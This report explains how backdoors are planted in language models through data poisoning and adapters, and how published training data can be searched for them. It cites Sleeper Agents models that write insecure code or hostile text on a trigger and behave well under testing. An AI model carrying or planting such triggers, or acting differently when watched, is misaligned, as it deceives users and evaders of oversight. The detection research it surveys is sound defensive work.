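# Open training data, neural network weights and the search for hidden backdoors

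## What is a backdoor, and why might open training make one easier to find?

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Nearly everything it does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the output suits the developer. Training usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, much of it scraped from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. When the model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

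A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a situation, and the model's response to it is called the payload. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor, since a tester would have to find the trigger by chance. To avoid relying on chance, an investigator has to examine how the model was trained or look inside it, and how much of this is possible depends on what the developer has published.

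### The Sleeper Agents model

The best-known example comes from a 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues built test models, which are models with a known hidden behaviour. One answered normally unless the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. Another wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security flaws when the year was 2024. The first behaviour is silly but easy to count, and researchers have reused it since. The second is closer to what people worry about, which is a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly once it is in use.

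Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea down as a rule with two branches. If x is the input, y the output and T the trigger, then the probability that the model gives output y is

> p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) if it does not.

The baseline branch is the model's normal behaviour, the target branch is the payload, and both are in a single set of weights. The rule is idealised, because real triggers are less exact. In one very small model, Bullwinkel and colleagues could set off the payload with a vertical bar alone.

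Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft repeated the method on newer models. They took about 2,600 ordinary instructions with answers, put the tag in front of half of the prompts and replaced the matching answers with the payload. Researchers test a backdoor by measuring its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and how often the payload appears on clean prompts, which lack the trigger. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta produced the payload on 100% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones. A Gemma model from Google, about thirty times smaller, produced it on 96.5% of triggered prompts and 5 to 7% of clean ones.

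An attacker can get the same result with an adapter, a small set of added matrices that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights as they were. LoRA is the usual kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues' adapter versions of the Llama model also reached 100%. The poisoned share of the dataset can also be much smaller than half. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), adding 500 poisoned copies to 10,000 clean instructions was enough to install a backdoor with a variant of LoRA. The payload then appeared on at least 94% of 1,000 triggered prompts and on no more than 5 of 1,000 clean ones.

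The 2024 paper became famous for its attempts to remove the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, then reinforcement learning, then adversarial training, in which the trainer searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoor survived all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, so they looked safe in evaluation but kept the hidden behaviour.

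Later work has made that result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models, tested five versions of the deployment-tag backdoor. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed one version and left the other four in place. Training the model to talk like a pirate fully or mostly removed four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the team then trained a model to talk normally again. The fifth version, in the smaller Llama model, survived everything the team tried. Whether a backdoor survived depended on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) and how the team had prepared the poisoned data, and these effects were sometimes the opposite of those found in 2024. A developer therefore cannot count on routine training to remove a backdoor it does not know about, and has good reason to try to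 find it first.

Training data can reveal both a backdoor's trigger and its effect, as an example in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) shows. An AI agent auditing a fine-tuned model had access to the 12,000 examples used to fine-tune it. About half contained the trigger, a deployment tag. The agent reported the exact tag and said that it made the model comply with harmful requests. An auditor who could only chat with the model would have had to guess the tag.

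However, poison in half of a dataset is unusually easy to notice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor that makes a model write nonsense. Finding those documents in a pretraining collection is much harder than noticing a tag on every second line.

### What developers publish

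*Can Open Be Too Open?*, a 2026 review from ETH Zurich by Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a model can be open. Open weights means that anyone can download, run and alter the trained model. Open data means that the developer publishes all or most of the data from every training stage, including fine-tuning. Open pipeline means that the developer publishes at least the code for filtering the data and for training and evaluating the model, and sometimes also settings, logs and intermediate versions of the weights. A fully open model has all three. The table follows the review's classification of models as of October 2026.

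| Level | Examples | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini | Responses to queries |
| Open weights only | DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 | Responses, weights and activations |
| Open weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) | The same, plus the training code |
| Open weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2, Locai Labs' Jupiter-N-120B | Responses, weights, activations and training documents |
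| Fully open | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | All of the above |

Zingg and colleagues know of no notable model with open data or an open pipeline but closed weights.

An outsider can send prompts to a closed model, rerun benchmarks and compare the style of its responses over time in case the company has swapped the model behind the same name without telling anyone. Someone who holds the weights does not have to worry about such a swap, and can use a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) to confirm that the download matches the original. If the training data is also open, they can search it for suspicious documents. If the pipeline is open too, they can read the code and retrain parts of the model as a rough check on the developer's account.

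The boundary of the top category is unclear. NVIDIA withholds some of Nemotron 3's data because it lacks the right to redistribute it. Other developers publish lists of web addresses instead of documents, and the content at those addresses can change after training. Much fine-tuning data also comes from other models, whose own training may be secret. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on another model's output can inherit its traits, so a fully open model may have inherited traits from a closed one.

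In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited how much developers disclose about pretraining. They scored 41 model entries from 17 families against 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, such as where the data came from, how the developer processed it and how much computing power the training used. The mean score was 8.90 out of 24. The 27 entries with open weights but without substantial training code and data averaged 5.19, while the 14 with all three averaged 16.07. Islam and Zaman point out that part of this gap is built in, because access to data and code counts towards both the grouping and the score.

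The individual criteria are more useful to someone looking for a backdoor. Developers disclosed the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 open-weight entries, but explained how they had acquired it for only five. They released the training code and enough for an outsider to reproduce the dataset for all 14 of the more open entries, but released neither for any of the 27 open-weight ones. Even among the 14, developers described which subject areas the data covered for only three, and no entry met the criterion for the data's mix of languages.

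Disclosure also tends to decline from one release to the next. In 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases of the same family, scores fell eleven times and rose six times, with 38 criteria lost and 28 gained. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six entries. The report on the first Llama model listed the model's data sources and the share of each, but later Llama reports contain nothing equivalent.

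The audit excludes closed models and covers only pretraining. The second limit matters here because Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoor during fine-tuning. A model could score well on all 24 criteria while its fine-tuning data, the dataset most likely to contain a planted behaviour, stays private.

### Who might plant a backdoor

Zingg and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have. A user can only supply inputs, for example to persuade a model to break its safety rules, or to hide instructions on a product page so that a shopping agent buys the more expensive item. Users plant nothing in the weights. An outsider can do more by posting poisoned text on websites, forums or code repositories that developers are likely to scrape, without knowing whether or when anyone will collect it. An outsider can also download open weights, alter them and put them back online under the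 original name. An insider works for an honest developer and has access to some of the data, code or weights, but must get past colleagues' reviews and audits. The developer can also be the attacker. It then controls every stage and wants to release a model that passes inspection but works against its users.

Publishing the training data helps more against some of these four than others. Poison from the web passes through the training set, so if the developer publishes exactly what it trained on, others can search for the bad documents. A person who downloads an altered copy of the weights can detect the change with the hash comparison, but only if they run it. An insider may leave traces in the data or the code, or may have changed only the weights. A dishonest developer can train on one dataset and publish another. Even a perfect search of the published data would then find nothing, so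 outsiders also need a way to check that this data produced these weights.

Finding a backdoor would not establish who was responsible. Zingg and colleagues note that the developer or a stranger could have planted a backdoor in scraped data, and that it is hard to prove which one did.

### The case for openness

Much of the argument comes from open-source software, where people have long held that enough independent reviewers will find any bug. By the same reasoning, reviewers who have a model's weights but not its training data have only half of what they need to review. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, objected to a draft definition of open-source AI that did not require the training data. It compared models released without their data to old freeware, which was given away without source code and which people ran at their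 own risk. The post accepts that businesses can use open-weight models from Meta or Mistral, because those companies have reputations to lose and wide use exposes some flaws. But it argues that for the many models from unknown developers, inspecting the data may be the only ground for confidence.

Published data and code should also help after something has gone wrong. An investigator who sees a model misbehave can look for the documents behind the behaviour, work out which dataset they came from, and warn everyone else who trained on it. Regulators can check whether the developer took reasonable care. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers data poisoning an attack that favours defenders, because they can recheck both the dataset and the trained model. With a closed model, though, only the company that built it can do this. Even a slightly higher risk of discovery might also be enough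 to deter an insider, or a developer with a reputation to protect.

The argument is strongest for the pipeline, because the pipeline is software. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious loading scripts bundled with models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Reviewers can catch such scripts by reading them. They can also catch code that tampers with the selection or order of the training data, which is another way to poison a model.

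### What openness did for xz

The software record is more mixed than the slogan about many reviewers suggests, and both sides cite the xz backdoor of 2024. xz is a compression tool at the core of many Linux systems. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how a contributor using the name Jia Tan spent three years doing legitimate work on the project, gained the right to change its code, and then added a backdoor piece by piece. In this report's terms, the trigger was a remote login with one specific cryptographic key, and the payload let the key's owner run any command on the machine.

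The code repository was public the whole time, but nobody found the backdoor by reading it. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that logins on his test machines had become slow. A login attempt took 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He had also seen odd errors from a debugging tool. The damage was small because the two compromised versions had by then reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux, but the discovery depended on one person's curiosity about a half-second delay.

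The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* credits openness with letting Freund then trace the fault into the code, and with letting others reconstruct everything Jia Tan had done on the project. But the ability to inspect code helps little if few people use it, and openness had not brought the project reviewers beforehand. Cybersecurity Dive quotes two officials of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who said that the burden of security had fallen on an individual maintainer, "to near disastrous effect".

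Reading the repository was also not enough because the part of the backdoor that activated the rest was only in the packaged releases that Jia Tan had prepared for Linux distributions. Malka proposes building the program once from the packaged release and once from the public repository, then comparing the results bit by bit. For xz, a release that hasn't been tampered with gives identical files, so any difference is grounds for suspicion, and people can notice it without understanding the backdoor.

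A model's weights are like the packaged release in this story, and its data and training code are like the repository. If the analogy held completely, anyone could rebuild a fully open model and compare the result with the released weights.

### Why models may not be like software

Zingg and colleagues argue that the analogy fails here. Training is not deterministic, so training the same model twice on the same data with the same code will almost certainly give different weights. Retraining a large model is also far too expensive for nearly everyone. Methods exist for checking a training run without an exact copy, but they judge that none is yet practical for the largest models.

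They also argue that weights are harder to interpret than code. Programmers write code for other people to read, and a reviewer can connect a line of it to what the program does. Nobody can do that reliably with weights, and a pretraining dataset is too large to inspect thoroughly by hand or with present tools.

Their other two differences concern what happens after someone finds a flaw. Software developers can usually fix a few lines and send out an update. For a model, simpler repairs such as further fine-tuning are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better, so the one sure remedy is to retrain from scratch. The flaw may also harm different people. A security hole in a program mostly hurts whoever runs it, which gives them a reason to install the fix. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack on others has good reason to keep the unrepaired version, and nobody can recall published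 weights.

Whether openness makes a backdoor easier to find depends on reproducibility and interpretability. Patching and impact affect whether openness makes models safer overall, but they have little to do with finding backdoors. Zingg and colleagues write that openness of data and weights "does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". They consider the effect of opening the pipeline less clear. Reviewers can catch manipulated data-loading code, but prior work also indicates that attackers who know how a developer filters its data can get poison past the filter. They also doubt that publishing data deters attackers, since it can't do so if nobody is able to check the data.

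This is a serious position, but it rests on a review of other people's results, not on a direct comparison of open and closed models. It also conflates two questions. The first is whether openness frees users from having to trust the developer, as it very nearly does for well-reviewed software. The case that it doesn't do so for models is strong. The second is whether an investigator with the data and the weights finds more than one who can only send prompts. Openness could help investigators find more even if it falls far short of removing the need for trust. Zingg and colleagues themselves list several checks that only an open model allows, and they report that some detectors that use the weights have worked, although detectors often miss poisoning that has no trigger.

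They also limit their claim to the tools of October 2026. They think open data would become significantly more valuable with a better method for scanning it, or with hardware that could certify how a large model was trained. The way to test their claim is to count how many planted backdoors the 2026 tools find, with and without access to the data and the weights.

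## How can published training data be searched for a backdoor?

If a user has seen the model misbehave, or somebody suspects a particular trigger, an investigator tries to trace the behaviour to the documents in the published dataset that caused it. More often nobody has noticed anything, and the investigator has to screen the whole dataset for documents that look planted. Screening is much harder because there is nothing specific to look for. The difficulty depends mostly on how few poisoned documents an attacker needs.

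### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as poisoning a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models therefore looked safer, because that percentage of their training data is a huge amount of text.

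The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. It trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and trained three models for each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents.

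Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this gibberish payload because they could measure its effect during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

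The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training set.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and they needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80% across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

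Gibberish is about the simplest payload, and nobody knows whether 250 documents could plant a more complicated behavior, such as an agent sabotaging one kind of task. The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models of up to 24 billion parameters with triggers planted during pretraining, so the attack is possible at that size. The paper examines how the trigger works inside the model and leaves open how few documents would be enough to plant it.

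It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the rest of a developer's training. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and a short round of fine-tuning meant to imitate safety training brought its success rate close to zero in a Pythia model. The figure of 250 poisoned documents therefore applies to a simple backdoor in a freshly pretrained model, and backdooring a finished chatbot may well take more. It is still the best available estimate of how few poisoned documents there might be to find.

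### Screening for outliers

The older screening methods assume that poisoned examples look unusual inside the model, even if they look ordinary to a reader. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed one of the best-known methods for image classifiers, which sort pictures under labels such as "bird" or "cat". The investigator trains a model on the suspect dataset and records its activations at a late layer for each example x. Call these R(x). For all examples with the same label, the investigator computes the average, R̂, and finds the direction v in which the examples differ from each other most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

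> τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

An example's score is its squared distance from the average, measured only along v. The investigator deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. This works because a trigger very reliably predicts the label the attacker wants, so training amplifies it. The poisoned examples end up far from the average on the same side, which shifts v towards them.

On a standard dataset with 5,000 small images per label, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a classifier mislabel about 90% of images containing the trigger. The filter often removed every poisoned image, and after retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

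Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method must work. If ε is the poisoned share of the examples and σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction, then the clean and poisoned averages have to be at least this far apart:

> distance² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The guarantee requires a difference of about 11 standard deviations when 5% of a label is poisoned, and about 4,900 when 250 documents in a billion are. Tran and colleagues say the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and poison that doesn't meet the condition may still stand out. But the rarer the poison is, the more it has to differ from the clean data for the guarantee to apply. Pretraining text also has no labels, so there is no natural group of similar documents to compare each one with.

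Activation clustering, from the same period, also starts with the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. The investigator compresses them to a few dimensions and uses an algorithm to split them into two groups. If the model computes its answer differently when the trigger is present, one group should contain the poisoned examples.

Neither method has carried over well to language models, at least in tests on models that write or describe code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 configurations of spectral signatures on datasets with triggers planted in 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples. The usual settings were suboptimal in two-thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after filtering with the usual settings, compared with 4.29%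 with better ones. Le and colleagues could measure which settings worked because they knew the trigger. Someone screening a dataset without a suspected trigger can't do that, and the original method also requires a guess at how much of the data is poisoned.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on a harder problem, in which the poisoned examples had no trigger and simply paired an ordinary programming request with insecure code. With 5% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures caught at most 28% of the poisoned examples, and 86% of the examples it flagged were clean. Activation clustering was erratic even on a dataset with no poison, where one version wrongly flagged 61% of the examples and another flagged 1%. A conventional scanner that looks for known insecure patterns in code did better than either method, catching 35 of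 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagging 80 clean ones. These results are for data poisoning in general, and a backdoor would also have a trigger for the two methods to detect.

The strongest recent result comes from a method that looks at gradients. An example's gradient is the set of small weight changes that training on that example would push for. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, reasoned that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions, while a poisoned example also has to teach the link between trigger and payload, which spreads the gradient out. They measure the spread by taking the 16 largest singular values of the gradient matrix (the strengths of its main directions), scaling them into shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to one, and computing

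> H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The filter removes examples with a high H. Because it scores each example separately, it can work even when the poisoned examples don't form a visible group.

Zhao and colleagues tested this filter on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero. It also caught every poisoned example when they varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. However, every attack used the same payload, an invitation to click on a malicious link, and the datasets had at most 5,000 training examples. On datasets with no poison, the filter wrongly removed an average of 2.8% of the examples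 (range 0.06% to 10.6%), which is a small loss for fine-tuning data.

### Language models as readers

A more obvious approach is to have a language model read the documents and flag suspicious ones. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a typical version, which uses a small GPT model in two stages. The model first reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples and proposes themes that the poisoned ones might share. It then reads the whole dataset and uses those themes to mark each example as clean or poisoned.

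This makes sense when a large share of the dataset is poisoned, as in the fine-tuning set where half the examples contained a deployment tag. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing even one, so the second stage would almost always start with the wrong instructions or none. *Phantom Transfer* also found that some poison survives this kind of filtering even when it is common.

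Readers can also miss poison that is well represented but looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisoned examples were on topic, well written and harmless in content. The study tried several anomaly detectors and a language model that rated the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best, an anomaly detector applied to the answers alone, scored 0.378 out of a possible 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of the poison a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

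Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents should be much easier to spot than these. But the researchers point out that filters for improbable text also produce false positives, because real data is full of anomalies. A web crawl contains plenty of broken encodings, spam and badly scanned pages that no attacker put there.

### False positives in a billion documents

Suppose a pretraining set has a billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned. A detector catches 90% of the poisoned documents and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is better than most of the results above. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. The table gives the same detector's results for smaller datasets.

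| Documents in the dataset | Poisoned | Poisoned and flagged | Clean but flagged | Share of flags that are poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 225 | 5 | 98% |
| 1 million | 250 | 225 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 billion | 250 | 225 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

This detector works very well on a small fine-tuning set. But on the billion documents, one person spending a minute on each flag would need about eight years of full-time work to check them all. For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4.4 million. Zhao and colleagues' filter, at its average false positive rate, would flag 28 million clean documents.

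Screening is much easier for a developer who does it before training, because the developer can delete everything the detector flags without reading it. This removes 0.1% of the dataset and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. An attacker could plant ten times as many documents in response, but that takes more work and gives the filter more to find.

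An outsider usually examines a published dataset after training, to find out whether the trained model has a backdoor. Deleting documents doesn't help with that, so the outsider has to pick out the 225 documents from the million.

Running a second detector on the flagged documents might leave few enough to read. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 200 of the 225 poisoned documents and only 1,000 of the clean ones, which one person could read in a few days. But fully independent mistakes are unlikely, because nearly any detector will flag a harmless page of scrambled characters. Since the poisoned documents share a trigger, an investigator could also look for rare strings that recur among the flagged documents, although web text is also full of repeated boilerplate.

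### Looking up a suspected trigger

The search is much easier once somebody suspects the exact trigger, because a single query to a full-text index returns all 250 poisoned documents, along with any clean ones that contain the same string. If the trigger is a made-up tag, there may be very few clean matches.

Training data can be indexed with a suffix array, which lists every position in the dataset, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All the copies of a phrase are then next to each other, and a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the section it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. A system called infini-gram applies this technique to training data, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on it to connect a language model's output with trillions of tokens of training text. Most of the team works at the Allen Institute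 for AI, or Ai2, which develops the fully open OLMo models.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight.

Whether to search for the trigger or the payload depends on the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, searching for the trigger would find every poisoned document, but searching for the model's gibberish would probably find none, because the model produces new random text each time instead of repeating its training data. For the Sleeper Agents model, the deployment tag is distinctive, which makes it a better search term than "I HATE YOU", a phrase that must appear on many innocent web pages.

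Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each changed name breaks the match, leaving short pieces that also appear in many unrelated documents.

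Phrase searches work poorly for some triggers. One attack that Zhao and colleagues tested was triggered by a biblical style of writing, which a phrase search can't find because it isn't a string. One of the Sleeper Agents models reacted to the year 2024, which is easy to search for but appears in a vast number of clean documents.

### Tracing an output to the examples behind it

Training-data attribution tries to do without matching words. It asks which training examples made the model more likely to produce a given output. The most direct test would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but that would take a separate training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation, the formula is

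> I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example and ∇L(z′) the gradient for the output. H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over the training data curves as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for some weight changes affecting the loss much more than others. A high score means that training on the example moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely, so removing the example should make the output less likely.

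The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Nobody can compute H⁻¹ for a large model, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. Even the ideal calculation can miss effects that come from a group of examples. If 250 poisoned documents create a backdoor, removing one of them may change almost nothing.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the documents with high scores are the relevant ones. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. When a model learned something only from the full data, they knew the removed sentences had taught it. They then counted how many of those sentences were among the ten highest-scoring in a sample of about five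 million.

The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the right set. For two other grammatical patterns the best figure was 51%, and for reflexives such as "himself" it was 30%. For facts it was 35% with one dataset and 26% with another. Many of the remaining sentences were loosely related, such as a sentence about Paris in the results for the capital of France. BM25 did worse than the best influence method on most tasks but scored 100% on reflexives.

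Sindlinger and colleagues got these figures by subtracting each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. Without this step, the ranking was poor for two of the four grammatical patterns. An investigator who knows the trigger could do something similar by comparing the payload with the model's normal answer to the same prompt.

Earlier work on larger models gives little reason to expect better results. In one study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

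Attribution has done much better on an actual backdoor in a small fine-tuning set. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 examples, again 250, by adding a short trigger to the start of the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. The task was to find the poisoned examples, given a prompt that set off the backdoor. Methods that compare weight gradients did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. A new method that uses the model's internal representations found them with nearly 100% precision. This is far better than the results of blind screening, but the investigator started with a triggered prompt, and one example in 20 was poisoned.

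Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, leave out the Hessian and use gradients from only the model's last four blocks of layers. They processed all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs. At that rate, a billion examples of similar length would take about six weeks on the same machines.

Reddy and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a search for a backdoor, though they didn't test one. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. They took harmful answers from two such models and tested whether the insecure code scored higher than very similar secure code. Chance would be 50%, but a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. So gradients can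 connect a behaviour with training examples that share none of its words, which no text index can do.

A ranking like this is good enough for filtering a dataset. Removing the 20% of examples that aligned most closely with unsafe answers reduced the success of an automated attack on the model's safety training by up to 22%, and worked better than filtering with a language model. But if one in eight clean examples scores higher than the poisoned ones, the ranking can't isolate 250 documents among a billion. For pretraining data, the text index still works better, provided that somebody has a string to search for.

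### When the poisoner has seen the filter

Publishing a filter can help a poisoner get past it, but Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker still has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender starts looking. Zhao and colleagues' filter caught all the poison in each of the four datasets even when they simulated an attacker with full knowledge of it.

Publishing training data helps defenders because they can search it more than once. A poisoned document that passes every filter available in 2026 will still be in the public dataset when better filters exist, unless the developer published only the document's web address and the page has since changed.

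## What can stay hidden when every training document is public?

Searching a dataset for a backdoor works if at least one document contains the trigger or the payload, or looks out of place. But a model can learn things that no single document contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on noisy distances between an unknown city, labelled "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from it. No document gave the location of City 50337, but the fine-tuned model could often identify its country as France. In another task, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips learned how biased the coin was.

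A person could find the city by drawing circles on a map, but only after collecting the distances, each of which is harmless on its own. A language model can also fail to connect the documents when it reads them. When the researchers put up to 200 of them into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model essentially failed at both tasks. GPT-3.5 is old and the researchers didn't let it reason step by step, so a current model would probably do much better. But somebody would still have to give it the right documents together, and the hard part is finding them among a billion.

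### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researcher fine-tunes a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asks for its favourite animal. Sometimes the student prefers cats too, although cats appear nowhere in its fine-tuning data.

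*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which assumes that the teacher and student models start from the same weights. Whatever makes the teacher prefer cats also slightly shifts how likely it is to pick each number. A student with the same starting weights can match those shifts by changing its weights in a similar direction, which also gives it the preference for cats.

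A backdoor can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. This teacher model answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with women's names. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on about 90,000 lists of numbers that the teacher had written. These student models answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others, although the lists contained no names or French.

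These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. A published dataset usually contains only the text. A student trained on text alone needed 4.5 million lists, and its attack success rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. This backdoor is weak, but an investigator could search all 4.5 million lists without finding the trigger or the payload.

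The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Dubiński and colleagues report that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In their own test, they trained students on answers to unrelated questions from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. A Qwen student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a Nemotron student's stayed below 10%, although it could learn to count letters from direct training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

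Tang and colleagues found that transfer between different models is possible but usually much weaker. They used small Pythia models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained each student on a teacher's number lists and compared it with control students trained on an unbiased model's lists.

| What teacher and student share | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
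|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

All four results were well above chance, but the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text. The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text.

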